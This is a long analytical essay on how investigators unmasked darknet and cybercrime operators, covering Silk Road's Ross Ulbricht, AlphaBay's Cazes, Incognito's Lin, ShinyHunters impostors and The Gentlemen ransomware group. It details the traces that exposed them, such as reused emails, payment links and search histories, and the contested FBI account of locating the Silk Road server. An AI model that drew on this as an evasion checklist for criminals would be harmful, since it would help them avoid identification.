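Doxxing suits these feuds because an attacker needs only a rival's personal details, such as his address, whereas cheating him out of money requires access to it. It is also a credible threat against people within reach of the police, and sometimes against their families. According to CyberMaterial, a group called Tooda later hacked Doxbin after accusations against one of Tooda's members and published a Doxbin administrator's personal details. The leak included a list of people who had paid to keep their information off the site, so threatening to expose people can also be a business.

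After an arrest, chats on the suspect's phone may identify people who never made a mistake in public. According to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026), which summarises a report by the security company Cyble, police were operating Rey's access by 28 September. Anyone still messaging him then could have been writing to an investigator.

### The names outlast the arrests

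Arrests have removed individuals more reliably than they have ended groups. The Lapsus$ name reappeared in 2025, three years after the British arrests, as part of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. ShinyHunters had already survived the closure of forums it used, several arrests and the convictions of its founders, according to Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*. Its methods are also easy to pass on, since anyone who can convincingly impersonate IT support by telephone can use them without the founders.

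The continued use of a group's name is weak evidence that the group survives, because anyone can use the name. On 5 October 2026, a week after Rey's detention, a Telegram channel announced that ShinyHunters was back and would reopen an old crime forum. From 21 October, an account called SHINYCORP 2, which posed as Rey, offered data supposedly taken from Binance, Bank of America and others. Most of the data came from old breaches. Another persona, Espeon, threatened the telecoms company Orange and ran its own revivals of the old forum.

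Cyble judged both to be impostors. It found that they shared contact details while feuding in public, so the feud may have been staged. It also concluded that the real ShinyHunters was a different operation, which opened a new leak site on 23 November. This group had signed messages with two PGP keys from 2020 and pointed to a forum account from the same year. If Cyble is right, the 5 October announcement may also have come from an impostor, since the genuine group said it would avoid such forums.

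The keys are good evidence, but they show only that the signer has them. An old member could have passed them on, and police who control a suspect's computer may be able to use any keys on it. The returning group treats the key from its previous leak site as compromised.

If the original owners still hold the 2020 keys, at least one person from the early years either avoided arrest or returned after one. The group was publishing again eight weeks after Rey's detention. Its previous site had listed 161 entries in about a year, and 114 of the 157 victims it named were American, so the FBI has reason to keep looking. The operators say they will now post only through their old account on Exploit, which gives impostors and informers fewer places to approach them but also reduces their audience.

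## How investigators identified the operator of Silk Road

Investigators got the name of Silk Road's founder from a job advert that he had posted himself about 20 months before one of them noticed it. Nobody seems to have exposed him the way rivals exposed the leader of Lapsus$.

Silk Road was a darknet market, mainly for drugs, that ran from early 2011 until October 2013 and accepted only bitcoin. Prosecutors said thousands of sellers used it to sell about $183 million worth of illegal drugs, according to the appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017). The original criminal complaint put revenue at $1.2 billion and commissions at about $80 million, as PBS reported in *The Web's Biggest Illegal Drug Marketplace Is Shut Down by the FBI*. Part of the gap probably comes from converting bitcoin into dollars, since bitcoin's price rose enormously over those years.

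In January 2012 an adviser known as Variety Jones suggested that the site's operator call himself Dread Pirate Roberts, after a character in *The Princess Bride* whose name passes from one pirate to the next. The name hinted that Silk Road might also have had several owners. Its founder was Ross Ulbricht, a physics graduate who had tried day trading and started a video game company without success, according to the *Ross Ulbricht* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

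### The traces in the order Ulbricht left them

To attract customers to Silk Road, a market on Tor, Ulbricht advertised it on the ordinary internet. According to The Daily Dot, he posted on Shroomery, a site about hallucinogenic mushrooms, on 27 January 2011, posing as someone who had stumbled across the market. Two days later he joined a discussion called "A Heroin Store" on Bitcoin Talk, a bitcoin forum. Ars Technica's *The incredibly simple story of how the gov’t Googled Ross Ulbricht* (2015) quotes him as asking whether anyone had seen Silk Road yet and comparing it to "an anonymous amazon.com". He used the handle altoid on both sites.

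On 11 October 2011, altoid advertised on Bitcoin Talk for an "IT pro" to join a new company and told applicants to write to "rossulbricht at gmail dot com", Courthouse News reported. The pseudonymous security writer the grugq points out in *It Was DPR, in the Tor HS, With the BTC* that Ulbricht had never given altoid its own email address and, after months of chatting on the forum, used his real one.

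Ulbricht also registered under his real name on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. He asked how to connect to a Tor site using the programming language PHP, then changed the account's name to "frosty". The FBI obtained the original name with a subpoena, according to The Register (2013). The same nickname appeared in a key that gave an administrator access to Silk Road's server.

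The times of Dread Pirate Roberts's forum posts and clues in his private messages suggested that he lived in the Pacific time zone. In June 2013, someone at an internet café in San Francisco logged in to a server used to control Silk Road. Someone had accessed Ulbricht's Gmail account about 500 feet from the café, at a place that Krebs on Security (2013) describes as a hotel where Ulbricht was staying.

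The next month, Homeland Security agents visited Ulbricht's apartment about a package they had seized at the Canadian border. It was addressed to the apartment and contained nine false identity documents with his photograph. He mostly refused to answer questions, but said that "hypothetically" anyone could buy drugs or false documents on a site called Silk Road, according to Techdirt's *FBI's Case Against Silk Road Boss Is A Fascinating Read*. The agents recognised him from the photographs but did not suspect that he ran the site.

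### The order in which investigators found them

The US government began investigating Silk Road in 2011, when officers intercepted packages of drugs at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Two years later, it still knew the operator only by his handle.

Gary Alford, an investigator at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, reasoned that someone must have told the first customers where to find the site. He searched Google for "Silk Road" together with ".onion", the ending of Tor site addresses, and limited the results to pages from before 31 January 2011. This left only pages by people who had known about Silk Road almost as soon as it opened, one of whom was altoid. Alford then read altoid's other posts and found the job advert with the email address.

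Alford was also lucky, because one of the posts survived only in another user's reply after altoid deleted the original. Ars Technica's report of Alford's testimony identifies this as the January post about Silk Road, but the New York Times profile of him, quoted in emptywheel's *The Heroic IRS Agent Story Should Raise More Questions About Silk Road* (2015), says it was the post with the email address.

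Alford had Ulbricht's name by early June 2013. Separately, the FBI located Silk Road's main server in Iceland that month and received a copy of its contents in late July. The site's code contained the address of the second server, which led investigators to the café. By the end of the summer, different parts of the government had a name, a neighbourhood and a set of false documents, but nobody had connected them.

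In early September a colleague of Alford's ran another background check on Ulbricht and found that Homeland Security agents had visited his home in July. Alford told the prosecutor, Serrin Turner, who discovered that Ulbricht lived very near the place where Dread Pirate Roberts had logged in. Jared Der-Yeghiayan, a Homeland Security agent who had investigated Silk Road for about two years, learned this on or around 10 September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ross William Ulbricht* (2015), a letter from prosecutors to the trial judge.

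From 17 September, the FBI obtained court orders to record when Ulbricht's devices were online and which addresses they contacted, though not what he sent. Agents found that those times matched Dread Pirate Roberts' activity on the site's forum.

### How the weak clues combined

Investigators got the operator's name from the email address. The nickname "Frosty" might eventually have led them to the name too, but only if someone had found the nickname on the server, connected it to Stack Overflow and asked for the account's earlier details. The other clues were useful mainly for checking whether someone they already suspected was the operator.

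Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators had started with a list of 10,000 bitcoin enthusiasts. If a tenth lived on Pacific time, 1,000 would remain. Schneier notes in *Silk Road Author Arrested Due to Bad Operational Security* that Dread Pirate Roberts often cited the free-market economist Ludwig von Mises, and that Ulbricht had a profile on the Mises Institute's website. If one in 20 of the remaining people shared an interest in Mises, 50 would be left. If one in 500 of those had a link to a place within a short walk of the café, the expected number of chance matches would be 0.1.

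The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Mises was probably popular among early bitcoin users, and if half of them admired him, the expected number of chance matches would be one. Investigators also had no such list, because they could not check whether someone had stayed near the café until they had a name.

Weak clues also led Der-Yeghiayan to suspect the wrong person, Mark Karpelès, who owned Mt. Gox, then one of the largest bitcoin exchanges. Karpelès controlled a server that hosted a website giving directions to Silk Road. Websites linked to him used some of the same software as Silk Road, and a busy drug market would bring his exchange more customers.

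In mid-August 2013 Der-Yeghiayan obtained a warrant to search Karpelès's email, which showed that he also ran a business renting server space. The website belonged to one of its customers, who had registered it under the name "Richard Page". Agents later found that false name in a file of aliases on Ulbricht's laptop. Without the website, the other two clues were weak evidence against Karpelès, since the software was free to anyone and any exchange owner would have had the same motive. Prosecutors gave this account to stop the defence from blaming Karpelès, so they had a reason to minimise the case against him, but the alias on Ulbricht's laptop strongly supports their explanation.

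### Why the tip waited three months

Popper's New York Times profile, *The Tax Sleuth Who Took Down a Drug Lord*, describes Alford arriving at work on a Monday in June convinced that he had solved the case. His supervisors showed no interest, and he assumed at first that other agents had already investigated Ulbricht and ruled him out.

Alford kept collecting evidence and entered Ulbricht's name in a Drug Enforcement Administration database of suspects, beside the names altoid and Dread Pirate Roberts. But he could not get the subpoenas or surveillance he wanted, and prosecutors did not tell him about important developments. He blamed the IRS's low status among the agencies involved.

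Alford's evidence may also have looked weaker in June than it does now. It showed that someone using Ulbricht's email address had mentioned Silk Road very early and shared some of its operator's opinions, which could also have been true of an enthusiastic first customer. The café would have made the evidence much more persuasive, but Alford apparently did not know about it until September.

### The arrest

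Police had more success with Silk Road's staff. They found low-level administrators, persuaded them to cooperate and took over their accounts. In July 2013 Der-Yeghiayan took over the account of a moderator called Cirrus, which gave him access to a private staff chat. Dread Pirate Roberts paid him $1,000 a week without realising he was a federal agent, according to International Business Times' *Silk Road mole*.

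Staff who knew Dread Pirate Roberts only by his handle could not tell investigators who he was, but they could help agents catch him while he was logged in. This mattered because agents might not have been able to read his laptop if it was locked.

On 1 October 2013, plain-clothes agents watched Ulbricht enter a public library in San Francisco. At about 3:08 p.m., Dread Pirate Roberts appeared in the staff chat. Der-Yeghiayan, writing as Cirrus from outside the building, asked him to look at a message users had flagged, which would make him log in to the site as its administrator. When Roberts asked which post, Der-Yeghiayan knew he had the page open and signalled the other agents to move in, Motherboard reported. They took the laptop with the same chat still on its screen. Ulbricht also had open a page called "Mastermind", which only Dread Pirate Roberts could use.

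On 2 October, authorities shut down the site and announced his arrest. Some accounts wrongly give that date for the arrest itself.

### What the laptop proved

At his trial in early 2015, Ulbricht admitted that he had created Silk Road. His lawyers argued that he had sold it in 2011 and that its real operator had lured him back near the end to take the blame. The prosecution therefore had to show who had run the site in between.

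According to Lynch, agents searching the laptop found thousands of pages of chats with staff, a journal about running the site, accounts of its income and expenses, and a copy of its database. The laptop also held about $18 million in bitcoin, and investigators traced about 89 per cent of it to Silk Road's servers. Agents also found the private PGP key that Dread Pirate Roberts used to sign his announcements. The matching public key had never changed, so the same private key had signed every announcement.

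A seller could have handed over such a key with the business, so the key does not rule out a change of owner. The defence also suggested that someone had hacked the laptop and planted files. An FBI agent acknowledged that the laptop had crashed while investigators were copying it and that it was hard to tell whether it had contained malicious software at the time.

Prosecutors responded by comparing the files with records held elsewhere. The journal described growing mushrooms near Bastrop, Texas, to sell on the site, and Ulbricht's Gmail account contained messages about renting a house there. An $89.54 air filter listed in Silk Road's expenses matched an Amazon receipt. These records helped authenticate the files, but the mushroom growing dated from the site's early period, when Ulbricht admitted he was involved.

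The evidence from January 2012 was more damaging because Ulbricht had supposedly left the site by then. Dread Pirate Roberts told Variety Jones that he was in Thailand, enjoying its beaches and jungles, and Ulbricht posted about a trip to Thailand on Facebook around the same time. Courthouse News reported that agents also found handwritten notes in Ulbricht's bedroom bin that matched a rating system Dread Pirate Roberts had announced in August 2013. A hacker who planted the chats would have had to match them to Ulbricht's travels, and could not have planted the handwritten notes.

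The best evidence for the defence came from Richard Bates, a friend who had helped with the site's programming. Bates testified that Ulbricht told him in November 2011 that he had sold Silk Road, and that Bates believed him. But in a chat that December, Ulbricht told Variety Jones that two people knew of his involvement and that "they think I sold the site and got out". Two people therefore knew for almost two years who had created Silk Road, while investigators were trying to identify him, and there is no sign that either of them gave investigators his name.

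### How the FBI found the server

The server in Iceland gave investigators the site's messages and sales records as well as the lead to the café. *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (Tarbell, 2014) gave the official account of how the FBI had found the server. Tarbell, who had been the lead FBI agent on the case, said that in early June 2013 he and a colleague typed entries into Silk Road's public login page and studied the data that came back. Each packet of data carries the internet address of its apparent sender, which for a Tor site should be one of Tor's relay computers. Tarbell said some packets carried a different address. When he typed that address into an ordinary browser, he saw the login page's CAPTCHA, a test that asks users to copy distorted letters to prove they are human. He concluded that faulty settings were leaking the server's real address.

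The defence thought this implausible. *Declaration of Joshua J. Horowitz* (Horowitz, 2014) examined the server's settings, which allowed connections to the market only from the machine itself and from a second server that passed pages to users. An outsider with an ordinary browser could reach only phpMyAdmin, a common tool for managing databases.

The access logs supported the challenge to Tarbell's account by Joshua Horowitz, a lawyer for Ulbricht. The government said the only record made at the time of what Tarbell described was 19 log lines, covering about two minutes on 11 June. All 19 were requests for phpMyAdmin files. The logs contained more than 168 million lines, of which 3,348 recorded visits from outside addresses. According to Horowitz, none of those visitors reached the market's login page. Tarbell's team apparently did not save the packets in which they said they first saw the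 address.

Independent researchers raised similar objections. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher quoted by Schneier in *How Did the Feds Identity Dread Pirate Roberts?*, said the logs showed the FBI contacting the address directly and getting a phpMyAdmin page. Others who had studied the site while it was running said its CAPTCHA came through Tor like everything else, according to Help Net Security's *FBI’s account of locating Silk Road’s server disputed by researchers*. iHLS's *FBI version of finding Silk Road server* reports that Nik Cubrilovic, a security consultant who had followed Silk Road since its first year, argued that he and many others would have noticed such a leak.

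Ulbricht's notes weaken Cubrilovic's argument. After an attack on the server in March 2013, he wrote that someone must know its real address, and he moved the site to a new server. He recorded further leaks in May. Horowitz also had no copy of the settings from before 7 June, so the site could have leaked its address under an earlier version.

A leak is therefore plausible, but the official account of it is unreliable. The one surviving record contradicts Tarbell's claim that the login page appeared in his browser, and no record shows how he first got the address. The FBI had been investigating another server in the same Icelandic data centre since February, which might have helped it find this one, although Tarbell denied this. Some people suspected that the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, had helped, but prosecutors denied that too, according to Techdirt's *DOJ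 Says No NSA Help Was Needed To Find Dread Pirate Roberts* (2014).

The trial court never had to decide how the FBI got into the server. Prosecutors argued that even if the FBI had hacked it, the agency would not have needed a warrant to search foreign property that it knew contained criminal evidence. In October 2014, Judge Katherine Forrest refused to exclude the evidence. She accepted that Ulbricht had no expectation of privacy on the server, regardless of how the government had gained access, according to emptywheel's *A Remarkable Date for the Virgin Birth of the Silk Road Investigation* (2014).

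### Did officials ignore Alford on purpose?

emptywheel suspects that the server explains why nobody acted on Alford's tip. He reported Ulbricht's name in the same month that the FBI says it found the server. Officials who admitted that they suspected an American would have found it harder to treat the server as a foreigner's property, so they had a reason to leave the name alone. The blog also points out that a corrupt agent on the case was secretly making money from the site that summer and might have wanted the investigation to continue.

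This is possible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Der-Yeghiayan was still seeking a warrant for Karpelès's email in August, which would have made little sense if he had known about Ulbricht. The Homeland Security agents who met Ulbricht in July did not recognise his importance. A failure to share information between agencies would explain both facts, but it would not rule out that someone else on the case had seen Alford's database entry and kept quiet. emptywheel does not dispute what Alford said.

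### From a life sentence to a pardon

The jury deliberated for about three and a half hours and convicted Ulbricht on all seven counts, including drug trafficking, computer hacking and money laundering offences. On 29 May 2015 Forrest sentenced him to life in prison, partly because she found that he had paid for five murders, none of which appears to have taken place. The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence two years later. Variety Jones, whose real name is Roger Thomas Clark, received a 20-year prison sentence in July 2023, according to the IRS's *Senior Adviser to the operator of the Silk Road online black market* (2023).

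In January 2025 President Donald Trump pardoned Ulbricht, who had by then spent more than 11 years in custody.

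## Why the same security errors recur

In December 2014 the founder of AlphaBay, a new darknet market, sent his personal email address to people who joined its forum. By then Ross Ulbricht had been in custody for more than a year, and anyone who followed darknet markets could have read that a Gmail address had helped investigators identify him.

Other operators have exposed themselves through payments, servers they didn't fully control, or habits that matched those in their private lives. Many of the most useful traces date from before the operator had much to hide.

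### AlphaBay's welcome message

According to the indictment in *United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2017), Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Bangkok, started building AlphaBay in July 2014 and launched it publicly that December. He was "ultimately responsible for the website's operational security", and the site encouraged users to leave identifying details out of their profiles.

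AlphaBay's forum sent new members a welcome email. Its header, the technical information attached to a message, contained Cazes's Hotmail address, which included "Alex" and his birth year, "91". American investigators learned of this in December 2016, according to the court filing quoted in Vice's *Alleged Dark Web Kingpin Doxed Himself With His Personal Hotmail Address*. In 2008, someone using the handle Alpha02, which AlphaBay's administrator later used, had posted the same address and Cazes's full name on a technology forum.

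Cazes was a teenager in 2008 and had no obvious reason to hide his name. The old post became dangerous only when he reused the handle for a criminal business. The Daily Beast's *The Mistake That Brought Down AlphaBay, the Dark Web’s Biggest Market* reports that he had also used the Hotmail address for a PayPal account, and that he used the account to pay for membership of a forum where he boasted about his money and knowledge of cryptocurrency.

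People who joined AlphaBay in later years reported receiving no such email, and Inverse suggested that investigators might have had a tip. Presumably someone had kept an early message. Cazes couldn't recall emails already sent, even though he could change what the forum sent to new members.

On 5 July 2017, Thai police raided his home after investigators deliberately knocked AlphaBay offline. They found his laptop open and unencrypted, logged in as "Admin" to restart the site, according to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*. A document on the laptop listed his net worth as $23,033,975. He died in a Bangkok jail cell about a week later, apparently by suicide. Besides the email address, Bitcoin tracing helped confirm his identity.

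### A small payment from the wrong wallet

Rui-Siang Lin, a Taiwanese programmer, helped found the drug market Incognito in 2020 and later ran it under the handle Pharaoh. The market sold more than $105 million of drugs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* (2026). In June 2021 Lin speculated on a darknet forum that governments would not try to take over Tor when they could "catch a bunch of low hanging fruit with bad opsec".

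According to the FBI's January 2024 complaint in *United States of America v. Rui-Siang Lin* (U.S. Department of Justice), agents searched one of Incognito's servers, found the market's bitcoin wallets and followed the money on the blockchain to the wallet that had received the most.

A forum post by Pharaoh then helped them show that this wallet was his. On 23 May 2023 he complained that a swapping service, which exchanges one cryptocurrency for another, had confiscated one bitcoin he had sent about an hour earlier. The blockchain showed that the wallet had sent exactly one bitcoin to such a service 52 minutes before he posted.

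In March 2022, bitcoin from the same wallet had helped pay for an internet domain that cost about $20,000. The rest of the money came from a cryptocurrency account in Lin's name, and the buyer registered the domain with Lin's name, phone number and email address. The complaint lists the wallet's contribution as $22.09, but the bitcoin amount it gives was worth about ten times that. One of the figures is probably a misprint, but either way the payment linked Lin's criminal income to his real name and covered about 1 per cent of the domain's price or less.

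Lin also used swapping services to turn bitcoin into Monero, a cryptocurrency that is much harder to trace. In July 2021 the wallet sent 0.04 bitcoin to one of these services, which converted it into 6.7681 Monero. Twenty-one minutes later, the same amount arrived in an account that Lin had verified with his driving licence. Agents could link the two transfers without tracing the Monero because the amounts matched and the times were close together.

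Three larger swaps in May 2022 are weaker evidence. Deposits reached Lin's account within 40 minutes of each swap, but the amounts differed, and one deposit was larger than the swap's output.

### Searching for help during an outage

At about 23:30 UTC on 19 July 2022, the FBI took an Incognito server offline to copy it. Forty-eight minutes later, someone using Lin's personal Google account searched for "pm2 crashed". PM2 is a program that keeps web applications running.

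Other searches matched Pharaoh's work on the market. In May 2021 the user of Lin's account visited a page about fooling image-recognition software, and Pharaoh linked to the same page on a forum about ten hours later. That September the user searched for terms related to fair online gambling, five days before Incognito added a casino.

Investigators had years of searches to choose from, so a few would probably match the market's activities by chance. A search for "three-way conversation" the day before Pharaoh announced three-way chats would prove little on its own. The outage and the shared link are harder to dismiss as coincidence, because few people would have had a reason for both.

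The searches only helped investigators check a suspect they already had, as the weaker clues about Silk Road did. FBI agents obtained a warrant for Lin's email account on 22 November 2023, almost three weeks after officers had watched him pass through Toronto airport.

Lin knew something about security. While running Incognito, he taught police officers in St Lucia a four-day course on cybercrime and cryptocurrency. American authorities arrested him in May 2024 when he flew into New York on his way to Singapore, according to The Record's *Taiwanese national sentenced to 30 years for running darknet Incognito Market*. He pleaded guilty that December, and a judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

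### Who leaked The Gentlemen's database?

On 4 May 2026, the administrator of The Gentlemen, the ransomware group later robbed by its affiliate Azazel, acknowledged that an internal database called "Rocket" had leaked. According to Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen leak analysis*, the leaked chats ran from November 2025 to late April 2026 and came from Rocket.Chat, a program Conti had also used.

Check Point Research found the data on sale on 5 May and obtained about 44 megabytes of it, though the seller's screenshot showed more than 16 gigabytes. Webhosting.today's *A ransomware group's backend was leaked because their hosting provider got hacked* (2026) dates the sale to 4 May and reports that the full set was available for free by 8 May.

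Webhosting.today blames a breach at the hosting provider 4VPS, which on 2 May had disclosed an attack on its website and billing systems. 4VPS said that clients' data was intact. The Gentlemen confirmed that the breach had compromised part of the group's infrastructure, but claimed that its control panel, leak site and ransomware were unaffected. SOCRadar, a security company, reports an allegation that the attackers obtained login details for the group's storage during the breach.

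*No Manners Here* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead attributes the leak to "an alleged insider" but gives no evidence for this.

The hosting breach is the more likely explanation. 4VPS disclosed it before the administrator said anything, so he did not invent it to hide a betrayal, and the chats end only days earlier. The seller also published a file of the server's usernames and scrambled passwords, which normally only someone with full control of a machine can read. An ordinary affiliate probably would not have had that access, but someone who broke in through the host might have. Still, a trusted insider could have copied the same files, and the administrator had an obvious reason to blame a supplier instead.

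If the hosting explanation is right, The Gentlemen's conversations could have leaked without an insider's help, because the group had kept about six months of them on a server that depended on another company's security.

The leak also strengthened the case that the administrator, who wrote as zeta88, was the person previously known as hastalamuerte. Check Point Research noticed that zeta88's messages often repeated or adapted what hastalamuerte had written earlier. Someone else could have copied those messages, but affiliates in the chats also mentioned hastalamuerte by name. The group claimed 117 victims in June 2026, more than in any previous month, so the exposure did not slow it at first.

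### From a forum handle to a man in Izhevsk

On 10 June 2026 Krebs published a chain of evidence linking hastalamuerte to a named man in Izhevsk, Russia. This is a journalist's attribution, not a court's finding, and the man did not respond to several requests for comment.

In April 2020 hastalamuerte gave a Telegram username on a crime forum. Telegram accounts also have an ID number, which stays the same when the username changes. A company that collects leaked data had connected this account's ID to a Russian phone number, which records from hacked Russian government databases assigned to the man Krebs named.

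Each step could be wrong, since phone numbers change hands and leaked databases contain errors. If each of the three steps from username to name independently had a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the whole chain would have about a 73 per cent chance of being correct.

Other evidence strengthens the chain. Someone registered a Zeta88 account from an internet address in Izhevsk in 2022, and a hastalamuerte account from a different address there in 2025. Many people live in Izhevsk, but this match does not depend on the phone number. Krebs also found that the owner of a forum account with a nickname linked to hastalamuerte had first registered it under a version of the man's name.

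When readers ask why so many Russian cybercriminals seem to do little to hide their identities, Krebs answers that most drifted into crime gradually, and that people of all nationalities make basic mistakes early in their careers, when they know less and have less to lose. Hastalamuerte fits this description. In June 2020 he joined a course on tools for breaking into networks, where his posts show him struggling to use them. Five years later he was running one of the world's most active ransomware groups under handles that investigators could connect to those posts.

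Krebs adds that hackers in a safe haven such as Russia may worry less about covering their tracks. An operator there may have taken a reasonable risk rather than made a careless mistake.

### Why old traces accumulate

A person hiding his identity has to avoid mistakes that leave a lasting trace for as long as he uses a handle, and sometimes for years before that, because an investigator can search at any time and needs only one good link to start with.

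Suppose someone has a 2 per cent chance each month of making an error that leaves a permanent trace. His chance of making no such error in 36 months is 0.98³⁶, or about 48 per cent. Over ten years it is about 9 per cent. If nine people who depend on each other for secrecy each run the same risk independently, the chance that none of them makes such an error in a year is about 11 per cent.

Nobody has measured the real rate, and it probably falls as people gain experience. But experience can't remove the traces someone left as a beginner. A person who ran a 4 per cent monthly risk of leaving a trace in his first year, and no risk after that, would still have a 39 per cent chance of having left one.

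An error does no harm until someone finds it and understands what it means. That can take years:

| Trace | When it appeared | When investigators or Krebs used it | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha02's forum post with Cazes's name | 2008 | Between December 2016 and July 2017 | 8 years or more |
| Cazes's address in AlphaBay's welcome email | December 2014 | December 2016 | 2 years |
| hastalamuerte's Telegram username | April 2020 | June 2026 | 6 years |
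| Lin's matching Monero deposit | July 2021 | By January 2024 | Up to 2.5 years |

The hastalamuerte gap runs to Krebs's publication, and police or security companies may have made the connection earlier.

Some traces last because outsiders save them. The archived pages that Booij and colleagues used to link sellers' accounts still held 21,544 PGP keys years after many of the markets had closed. Most sellers, though, seem to have made a new key for the trade, avoiding the early mistake of reusing one from before they started selling. Only 27 of the keys dated from before 2011, and the median key was 109 days old when it first appeared in the archive.

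### Good advice was available

Darknet users had plenty of sound security advice. In *How darknet market users learned to worry more and love PGP*, Dwyer, Hallett and colleagues (2022) ran a keyword search on 54,826 posts written between 2013 and 2015 on the forums of five markets. They read the 7,896 matching posts and kept 4,250 about technology, of which 2,272 offered advice.

Most of the advice was correct, meaning that it would reduce the threat it was meant to address. But about 95 per cent of the advice posts came from one market, Pandora, so the results may not apply to darknet forums in general. Most of the advice was also for buyers and sellers rather than operators, and the study could not show whether anyone followed it.

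Users seem to have worried a great deal about being cheated. Dwyer and colleagues labelled 871 of the posts as about dishonest sellers and 191 as about anonymity. The comparison probably understates the interest in secrecy, because 619 posts discussed cryptography.

Users also found the tools hard to use and repeatedly asked for help with PGP. One user told newcomers to think about security "EVERY SINGLE TIME" they used a market. That vigilance is difficult to sustain for years, and Lin's case suggests that expertise does not solve the problem. He knew enough to convert bitcoin into Monero but still sent the Monero to an account in his own name.

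### People who were not caught

Police and journalists identified Cazes, Lin and the man in Izhevsk, so their cases can't show how often such errors lead to exposure. Operators who made no serious mistakes, or whose mistakes nobody noticed, are mostly missing from court records.

Some operators who apparently avoided arrest are partly visible in public sources. Thai police arrested Cazes, but AlphaBay's second-in-command escaped and returned four years later, according to Wired's *He Escaped the Dark Web's Biggest Bust. Now He's Back* (2021). An administrator other than Lin appeared to lead Incognito until early 2022, then stopped posting. The complaint against Lin does not name this person, though the FBI may know who it was. All five markets that Dwyer and colleagues studied closed without any listed arrests. Two ended in scams, two closed after hacks, and one shut voluntarily.

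Simple mistakes may also look more important in published cases than they were, because prosecutors choose which evidence to disclose. A personal email address is easy to explain in court and reveals no secret investigative methods. The filing against Cazes gives the month investigators learned of his address, but published accounts of the filing don't identify who told them or explain how they found it.

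## Silk Road's murder plots and the agents who stole from it

According to prosecutors, Ross Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road as Dread Pirate Roberts, paid $730,000 in early 2013 to have six people killed. Nobody has found evidence that any of them died. Ulbricht knew the supposed killers only by their handles. One was an undercover drug agent who, along with a colleague, stole bitcoin from the site or its owner that same year.

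One plot targeted an employee, Curtis Green, and led to charges in Maryland that never came to trial. The other targeted a blackmailer and four more people, and a New York judge relied on it when she sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison.

### The theft that Green did not commit

Green, who used the name Flush, was a salaried administrator for Silk Road from about November 2012. He settled disputes and could see users' messages and reset their passwords.

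Carl Force, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agent in Baltimore, had been writing to Ulbricht since that April as "Nob", a smuggler who dealt in bulk. In December Nob complained that Silk Road's sellers wanted amounts too small to be worth his time. Ulbricht had Green look for a bigger buyer, according to the District of Maryland grand jury's *Superseding Indictment* (2013). Green found one, who gave Green's home as the delivery address. Undercover agents delivered a kilogram of cocaine there on 17 January 2013 and arrested Green. He soon agreed to cooperate and gave them his login.

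*Criminal Complaint* (Gambaryan, 2015), a sworn statement by the tax investigator who pursued the two agents, describes the theft that followed. On 25 January, Green showed Force's task force how to reset sellers' passwords and PINs. Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent and the group's computer forensics expert, was present. That afternoon and night, someone used such resets to take about 20,000 bitcoin, then worth about $350,000, from sellers' accounts.

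Ulbricht and an employee traced the theft to the Flush account. They also found an account called Number13, which had received the first 900 stolen bitcoins. But its user, posing as another victim, wrote to Ulbricht to ask for his money back and protested that he was only a buyer. Ulbricht replied, "You're all set, sorry for the trouble."

Gambaryan believed that Bridges controlled Number13, possibly with others. Two days before the theft, Number13 had sent 60 bitcoins to an undercover DEA account, on the same day that Force emailed Bridges asking him to top up that account.

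### Nob sells a death

On 26 January Ulbricht told Nob that police had arrested Green and that Green had stolen from users. He wanted someone to beat Green and make him return the money. The next day he asked Nob to "change the order to execute rather than torture", because Green knew a lot and might now talk. Green was already cooperating, and the thief was apparently one of the agents questioning him.

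They agreed on $80,000, half in advance. The first $40,000 went from an Australian payment company to a bank account in Washington on about 4 February. Ulbricht asked for a video of the death or, failing that, photographs. Force and Green staged the pictures with help from others on the task force. Bridges, who was suspected of the theft that Green had been blamed for, was supposed to work on the pictures too.

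On 16 February Nob sent Ulbricht photographs of Green apparently being tortured. Ulbricht replied, "a little disturbed, but I'm ok". Five days later he received a picture of what looked like Green's body. Ulbricht said he was angry that he had had to kill Green and wished that "more people had some integrity". He sent the other $40,000 around 1 March.

### Redandwhite sells five more

That month a seller called FriendlyChemist threatened to publish the names, addresses and orders of thousands of users unless Ulbricht made sure another user paid him. According to Lynch, Ulbricht first wanted FriendlyChemist's real identity so he could threaten him with violence. He then contacted Redandwhite, FriendlyChemist's apparent supplier, and hired him to kill FriendlyChemist.

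While haggling with Redandwhite over the price, Ulbricht mentioned for comparison that he had recently "had a clean hit done for $80k". That death had been staged, and the one he was negotiating probably was too. He agreed to pay $150,000 in bitcoin, received a photograph, deleted it and thanked Redandwhite for his "swift action".

Infosecurity Magazine's *Silk Road Shut Down, and Dread Pirate Roberts Arrested* quotes the New York complaint, which reported no record of a homicide in White Rock, British Columbia, on or about 31 March.

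Ulbricht next wanted to kill Tony76, a user who knew FriendlyChemist and might also endanger the site's anonymity. *Silk Road 1*, an analysis of the market, calls Tony76 its largest scammer up to 2012. Redandwhite offered to kill him for $150,000, but said he could recover Ulbricht's money only by attacking Tony76 at his home or office, which meant killing three associates too. Ulbricht deferred to redandwhite's "better judgment" and paid $500,000 for all four killings. On 8 April he noted that he had sent the payment to "angels", presumably the Hells Angels motorcycle gang.

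The evidence that Ulbricht ordered these killings is stronger than the evidence about Green, because it does not depend on Force. It includes chats and notes on Ulbricht's laptop, and an expert witness linked the payments for all five to bitcoin wallets on the laptop. Prosecutors thought Redandwhite had tricked him. FriendlyChemist and Redandwhite could have been the same person, which would explain why a killer appeared so conveniently, but that is speculation.

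### Kevin, French Maid and Death From Above

Force kept finding other things to sell to Ulbricht:

| Month in 2013 | Name Force used | What he offered | What Ulbricht paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Death From Above | Silence about Ulbricht's identity, for $250,000 | Nothing |
| June | Nob | False identity documents | 400 bitcoin, about $40,000 |
| August | Nob, on behalf of "Kevin" | Secrets from a corrupt official | 525 bitcoin, about $50,000 |
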